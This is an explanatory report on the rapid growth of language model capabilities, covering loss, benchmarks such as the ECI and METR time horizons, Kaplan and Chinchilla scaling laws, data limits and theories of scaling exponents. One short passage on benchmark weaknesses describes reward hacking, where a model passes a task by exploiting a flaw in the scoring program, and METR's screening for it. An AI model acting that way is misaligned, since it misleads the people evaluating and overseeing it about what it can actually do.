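# Why large language models' capabilities grew so quickly, and what remains unexplained

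## What a large language model is and how fast its abilities grew

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece, appends it to the document and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a letter, a working program or a mathematical proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on large language models.

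Their abilities have grown very quickly. In early 2020, the best model could reliably finish only software tasks that take a person a few seconds. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could reliably finish tasks that take a person about four hours. The four-hour figure comes from a chart that the technology writer Ramez Naam reproduces in order to criticise it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Developers know that over those years they used more computing power and more data, found better algorithms and added new kinds of training. It is far less clear how much each change contributed and why the combination works as well as it does.

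### Tokens, parameters and loss

The pieces of text are called tokens. Each is usually a word or part of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. Developers can train on so much text because the correct answers are already in it, so nobody has to label it by hand.

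The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss (in full, cross-entropy loss), the average surprise at the actual next token. The surprise at one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that a text continues with three tokens, and that the model gave the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.5) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 3 ≈ 0.924.

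Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.924 ≈ 2.52. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among about two and a half tokens. If it had given the middle token a probability of 0.5 as well, the loss would have been 0.693 and the perplexity exactly 2. A model with no knowledge, which spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, would have a loss of about 11.5.

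Loss is an average that weights every token equally. A predictable comma counts as much as the digit that makes a calculation right, so a small fall in loss can accompany a large change on the few tokens that matter for a task, or no change on them.

Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds information from the earlier tokens, weighted by those scores. This is how a pronoun can pick up the name it refers to. In the second step, a small network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. During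 training it can do this for every position in a text at once, which suits graphics chips because they perform many multiplications in parallel. This is a good part of why the design could grow so large.

### How developers make a current model

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of compute, or total calculation. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in this estimate. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions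 also occur in its training data.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check an attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running a test. Developers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The compute goes into both updating the parameters and generating attempts, and a hard problem may need a great many attempts before one succeeds.

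Finally, a model uses compute each time it answers a question, and this is called inference compute. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a 100-token answer from the model above takes roughly 2 × 10^13 FLOP. Recent models first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and 10,000 tokens of it would raise the total about a hundredfold. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' documentation, notes that users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot switch the reasoning off and that a single output can reach 128,000 tokens.

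So a higher test score may come from a longer pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, more reasoning per question or better elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for instance by giving it tools. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these contributed.

### The measured rise

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because every model fails it at first and every good model passes it some years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the known results.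 Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 on an earlier edition of the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and Epoch has since named the two models together at the top of the index.

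The table shows this alongside three benchmarks that were hard when they were released. MATH contains math competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields, collected because older tests had become too easy.

| Measure | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
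| MATH | under 7% (best model, 2021) | 94.8% (OpenAI's o1, 2024, on a 500-problem subset) |
| GPQA | about 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 91.9% (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2025, on the hardest subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (best model, January 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026, with tools) |

The developers reported the later benchmark results themselves. The last row also compares a model without tools to one with them, so part of the rise there is due to the tools.

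The ECI figures also need some care because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November brief gave it 169. Epoch changed its statistical method in between, though Bogaart and colleagues put the average effect at only about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. A difference of two or three points between editions therefore means little, and the rise of about 48 points since GPT-4 is accurate to within a few points at best.

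The scale also has no natural unit. It orders models fairly well, but the step from 130 to 140 may not be as large in practice as the step from 160 to 170. Naam cites a rough rule of thumb that five ECI points went with a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. If the rule held across the whole scale, 48 points would mean between nine and ten doublings, or tasks several hundred times as long. However, the rule is based on models in the middle of the range, and no one has been able to check it at the top.

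A single score also hides how much a model's ability varies by subject. Lee split the index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time. In software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, although GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

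METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length; for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. A model, equipped with tools, then tries every task six times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

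probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a reflects the model's general level and b how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50% horizon is the t at which a = b ln t. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter: by a factor of four if b is 1, and by more if the curve is flatter. The curve is an average over very different tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

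In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among more recent models the doubling time has been nearer four months. The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the trend too.

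A steady doubling in time horizon may not mean that ability is improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossing the flat range would appear to improve in a burst, but much of that burst would come from measuring progress in human task time.

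METR does not have enough long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and very long tasks are expensive to write and to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Beyond that length, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so one flawed task can change it substantially.

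METR has since tried to extend its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new evaluations, and the rest of its title describes these capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

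### What the measures miss

Contamination is a long-standing concern about benchmarks. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so any published test may end up in the training data, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. For this reason, METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires the companies that run the models for it to retain no data. A model can also get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program, which is called reward hacking. METR uses software to search for such runs and has people check the suspicious ones.

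The choice of tasks probably matters more, because keeping the tasks secret does not fix it. METR's older suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best on that kind of problem, so benchmarks tend to test models where training has been most effective. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with time horizons at very different levels, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

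In ordinary work, instructions are vague and much of the needed knowledge is known only to colleagues. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's own agents (models that act through tools over many steps) succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some kinds of code.

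Naam concludes from such data that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long. The gap is real, but less surprising than those multiples suggest. METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as longer on METR's scale. The 80% threshold also contributes. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so a horizon set at 50% success would be hours long. That rate was up from 23% in March, which shows that performance on real work is rising too. The benchmarks seem to reflect real growth but exaggerate how much models can do unaided in a workplace.

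### Four meanings of "understanding"

Some people say that nobody understands why these models became so capable, and others reply that engineers build them on purpose and know what they are doing. The two sides often mean different things by "understand." At least four kinds of understanding are relevant, and a person could have one without the others.

Before training a model, researchers can predict the loss it will reach from its parameters, data and compute. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs. These formulas can forecast loss well even if researchers don't know why loss follows them.

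Attributing progress means working out how much of an improvement came from more compute, and how much from better data, better algorithms, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Ideally, we could estimate how far the score would fall if one of these factors were removed. The ECI curve can't provide that estimate, because larger training runs and better-designed ones would raise it in the same way.

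**Predicting abilities** means saying in advance what a model will be able to do. In November 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, had turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Epoch found this by running the experiment. No one could have predicted it from the model's loss, and a general index would have given at most a hint.

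**Explaining internals.** The last kind concerns which calculations, among a trained model's billions of parameters, produced a particular output. Researchers call this work interpretability. It could show whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it from its training text, which can't be determined from test scores.

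## Experiments that vary model size, data and compute

The most direct way to measure what scale contributes is to train many models that differ only in their size and in how much text they see. Researchers fix a design and a source of text, then vary two numbers: N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. They record the loss that each model reaches and fit a curve through the results. Training compute follows from the other two numbers by the rule of thumb in the previous section,

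C ≈ 6ND.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can therefore be trained on only half as much text. If the curve fitted to small models also holds for larger ones, a developer can use a few hundred small runs to decide how to divide the compute budget of a large run between model size and text.

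### Kaplan's scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), carried out mostly at OpenAI, was the first influential study of this kind. Its models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and its datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. When only parameters (N), data (D) or compute (C) limited a model, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, D^−0.095 or C^−0.050 respectively. Doubling the parameters thus multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and ten times more compute, used optimally, multiplied it by about 0.89. The model's shape mattered much less. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping N constant changed the loss by only a few percent.

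They also estimated how to divide additional compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data grew as C^0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. This favoured very large models, and developers built them. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

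Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reversed the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted a single formula to all the results. The three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, and Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget.

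They tested this extrapolation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest one in the fixed-budget experiments, so the run tested the extrapolation far beyond their range. However, some of the improvement may have come from other changes. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, and smaller tests by the same team showed that the optimiser helped on its own.

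### Why the two studies disagreed

The implied model size grows much faster with compute under Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 than under Chinchilla's exponent of 0.50. A thousandfold increase in compute implies a model 155 times larger under Kaplan's exponent and 32 times larger under Chinchilla's.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a short run ended before its learning rate had fallen much, and its loss was higher than a shorter schedule would have given.

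Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for N began at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed per training step). Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, had also been far too long for small models, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate schedule to each run, but doing so lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each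 model size gave 0.50, even when the learning rate did not decay. This suggests that Hoffmann and colleagues had the right allocation, but that the learning-rate schedule explains little of why Kaplan's was different.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a negligible share of a large model but a big share of a tiny one. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial results for models of Kaplan's sizes, counted the parameters as Kaplan had, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. The two explanations overlap, although in Porian and colleagues' runs the counting accounted for well under half of the gap. Both papers trace the error to small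 models, where a modest distortion was enough to skew the extrapolation.

### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to Gopher, to Chinchilla and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided evenly so that N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The terms may not add up exactly because of rounding.

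| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term (A/N^a) | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Data term (B/D^b) | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 | 1.865 |

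Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, so it had too little training text for its number of parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.031 compared with Gopher, but its extra text lowers it by 0.088.

The last column shows diminishing returns. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.072. A second tenfold increase would lower it by 0.051, and a third by 0.036. Each increase removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E, so halving that remainder takes roughly a hundred times more compute. The first tenfold increase lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5, with a floor of 5.4. These reductions are small, but they don't measure how much more useful the model would be.

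The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they checked the fit by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them, and had stopped before it found the best values.

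The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both of the other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse, inflating the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The refit replaces the original constants and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports Chinchilla's practical advice.

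The new constants change other estimates considerably. They give a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half the original. They also place Chinchilla only 0.157 above the floor, compared with 0.247 before, so two fits to largely the same experiments differ by more than a third on how much loss further scaling could ever remove.

The fixed-budget method can also be biased. Researchers usually fit a parabola to find the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this gives biased answers even on artificial data without noise. For the published Llama 3 data from Meta, the bias implies a model somewhat too small for its budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They estimate the unnecessary compute at about $1.4 million, which is little for a run of that size.

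### Why developers train smaller models on more text

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay for compute every time someone uses the model, and that cost is proportional to its number of parameters, so training a smaller model for longer can be cheaper overall. This is called overtraining, although the model is still improving when training ends.

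According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion tokens of text to match Chinchilla's loss, and training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla did. Each token that the smaller model later read or wrote would take half as much compute, so the saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A model with many users may reach that total quickly, especially if it writes long chains of thought.

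Under the formula, no amount of text would bring a model with 7 billion parameters down to Chinchilla's loss, because its size term alone is about 0.18, more than Chinchilla's whole distance from the floor. Even so, developers have greatly increased the amount of text they use per parameter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe current practice as reaching 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

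### Running out of text

Overtraining uses a great deal of text, and the supply grows slowly. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web increases by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining has grown about fourfold a year. A developer who runs short can train on the same text several times, but the Chinchilla formula can't be used to estimate how much the repeated tokens improve the model, because it treats every token as new.

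Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out. The first few repetitions turned out to be almost as good as new text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after a single pass over 178 billion. To describe the whole pattern they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

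D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Take a developer with one trillion unique tokens. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 trillion new tokens, nearly the full four. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 trillion and forty passes about 14.9 trillion. The total can never exceed 16 trillion, however long training continues.

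If developers kept to Chinchilla's ratio while compute grew fourfold a year, they would need twice as much text each year. Four passes over the same text would then cover about two years of growth, and even the ceiling would cover only four years. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing Python code into the training text had about the same effect as doubling the data, even on tests of ordinary language alone.

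The formula is too optimistic about very long training. Under it, more repetition always helps a little, but in practice a model eventually overfits, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this and said that their formula did not cover it. Kim and colleagues studied it directly, using only 200 million tokens of text and setting no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes through the text or too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

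Much of this was due to the training settings. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, which makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and that larger models were then consistently better again. They improved the result further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. By extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods combined. Running many models takes a lot of compute, but they could train a single small model to imitate a group of eight and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

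More recent work has tried to include overfitting in the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition and found that strong weight decay reduces this penalty by about 70%, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separated the number of unique examples from the total number seen. His formula reduces to Chinchilla's when data are plentiful, and favours smaller datasets and more passes as data become more expensive. The advice is not settled yet, and *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises both studies for using the same training settings at every scale, much as Porian and colleagues had criticised Kaplan.

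A shortage of text therefore looks likely to make progress more expensive rather than stop it, because developers can get several times more out of the text they have by using more compute. It is less clear that the fivefold reduction in data would hold for a frontier model. Kim and colleagues estimated it for 200 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on. The gains persisted when they repeated the experiments with more text, but they relied on extrapolation for still larger datasets.

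### What the experiments establish

In these studies, researchers chose the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D) and tried to keep everything else the same. They could therefore attribute a fall in loss to scale, which is much harder when comparing models that different companies released in different years. Within a given training recipe, more parameters and more text cause lower loss, and the effect is regular enough to use in planning training runs.

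The benefit of a larger model depends on how it is trained, though the best balance between size and data seems fairly stable across datasets. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget analysis on a second collection of web pages and on computer code, the exponents for N were 0.50 and 0.53. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with strong weight decay, however, the size term shrank as N^−1.02, far faster than Chinchilla's N^−0.34. They used very little data, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a curve fitted to one training method is a poor guide to how well a better method would work.

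A lower loss doesn't determine which abilities improve. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The experiments also cover only base models, so we can't use them to predict what reinforcement learning or longer reasoning will add.

Researchers also don't know how far the curves extend. Chinchilla was a successful extrapolation, and OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's loss in a similar way. But Llama 3 used about 65 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that, at their largest budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law would predict. Pearce and Song showed that the relationship Kaplan and colleagues measured looked like a power law only because they tested a limited range of sizes. *Statistical Properties of Training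 & Generalization* (2026) raises the broader concern that the mathematical form of scaling laws may be partly an artefact of how researchers fit them.

A good theory could predict where scaling curves bend. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were accurate long before Newton explained them. It lists predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

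## Theories of why more compute lowers prediction error

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, describes how loss falls with model size N and training text D. The exponents a and b are the values that fit best. A theory should explain why the loss follows a power law over so many orders of magnitude, and why both exponents are near a third. In most proposed explanations, the power law comes from some property of the text, but in newer ones it comes from how networks learn. The two kinds of explanation differ on whether better data could make the curve steeper.

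### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that extra parameters let a network divide a space more finely. The vectors inside a network have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they probably lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions, d, just as ships at sea move on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The network has to give a prediction for every point on this surface, so it cuts the surface into cells and uses a simple approximation in each.

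If each cell has side s, covering the surface takes about s^−d cells. The number of cells is proportional to N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). Many networks approximate curves with straight pieces, and the error of a straight piece grows as s². The loss above the floor E grows as the square of that error, or s⁴. Therefore

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d).

On a two-dimensional surface, halving the side of every cell takes four times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth. In 20 dimensions, the same improvement takes about a million times as many parameters. This would explain why scaling continues for so long, because when there are many dimensions, even an enormous increase in parameters makes the cells only slightly smaller. It would also explain why different network designs often have similar exponents, since the number of dimensions depends mainly on the data and the task.

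Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate randomly generated ones with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring vectors in the trained network, and found that 4/a matched it closely. A simple image classifier also fitted well, but a language model did not. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, the formula implies about 53 dimensions, while the measured value for a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. They pointed out that the formula strictly gives only a minimum for the exponent, because the loss can fall faster if the data have a simple structure. The GPT-2 result satisfies that minimum, but the formula doesn't explain the exponent's actual value.

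Later fits make the mismatch worse. Kaplan's exponent came from a fit that left out the floor E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted results from Pythia, a family of openly available models, and found that leaving out the floor had nearly halved the exponent. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, the formula implies only about 12 dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead of 4/d and arrives at 5.7. Because the theory can give language about 6, 12 or 53 dimensions, it needs to be checked against an independent measurement, and the only one available disagrees with all three estimates.

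### Many skills, the most frequent first

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) credit Bahri and colleagues with extending the geometric argument to the amount of data, but they propose a quite different explanation. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They also suppose that a model has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

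Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed in a fraction p_k of predictions, with p_k ∝ k^−(1+a), and that lacking a skill adds a fixed amount g to the loss whenever it is needed. After the model has learned the first n skills, the excess loss is

L − E = g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^−a,

because the sum of k^−(1+a) over all k beyond n is approximately n^−a / a. A power law in how often skills are needed thus becomes a power law in the loss.

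If a = 1, then p_k = 0.61/k². The most common skill is needed in 61% of predictions, the second in 15% and the third in 7%. A model that has learned only the 10 most common skills lacks the one it needs in 5.8% of predictions. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. If g is 2, the excess loss for these three models is 0.116, 0.012 and 0.0012. A model learns each skill abruptly, but its average loss over many skills falls smoothly. The exponent a is much smaller for language, and at a = 0.34, learning ten times as many skills would still leave 46% of the excess loss.

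If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs to see a minimum number of examples of each skill to learn it. Rare skills then require disproportionately more text, and the exponent for data is a/(1 + a). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to repeated text: further passes supply no new examples of rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text.

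Given the predicted relation between the two exponents, Chinchilla's published size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, the size exponent is 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, and they found 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning each skill as it finishes the one before. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results.

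Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism can work, using a task they built from 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell as a power law.

The evidence from real language models was less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, though a simpler explanation is that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues suggested testing this by training several copies of each model from different random starting points. If the loss on a token, averaged across the copies, then declined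 smoothly with model size, the apparent jumps would have been noise.

They also tried to count skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. Between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, size was proportional to rank to the power of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it. Barkeshli and colleagues' correction of the Pythia exponent would change the prediction to roughly −1.16, which is also compatible with the result.

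### Exponents calculated from text

In both theories so far, researchers mostly inferred the dimension or the skill frequencies from the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text. In the paper's explanation, more training text lets a model use words further back in the text.

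The first measurement is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. It falls roughly as n^−β. A model has to detect this correlation in a finite sample of D tokens, where random noise is about D^(−1/2). It can therefore use tokens up to the distance at which n^−β equals D^(−1/2), which is

n\* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

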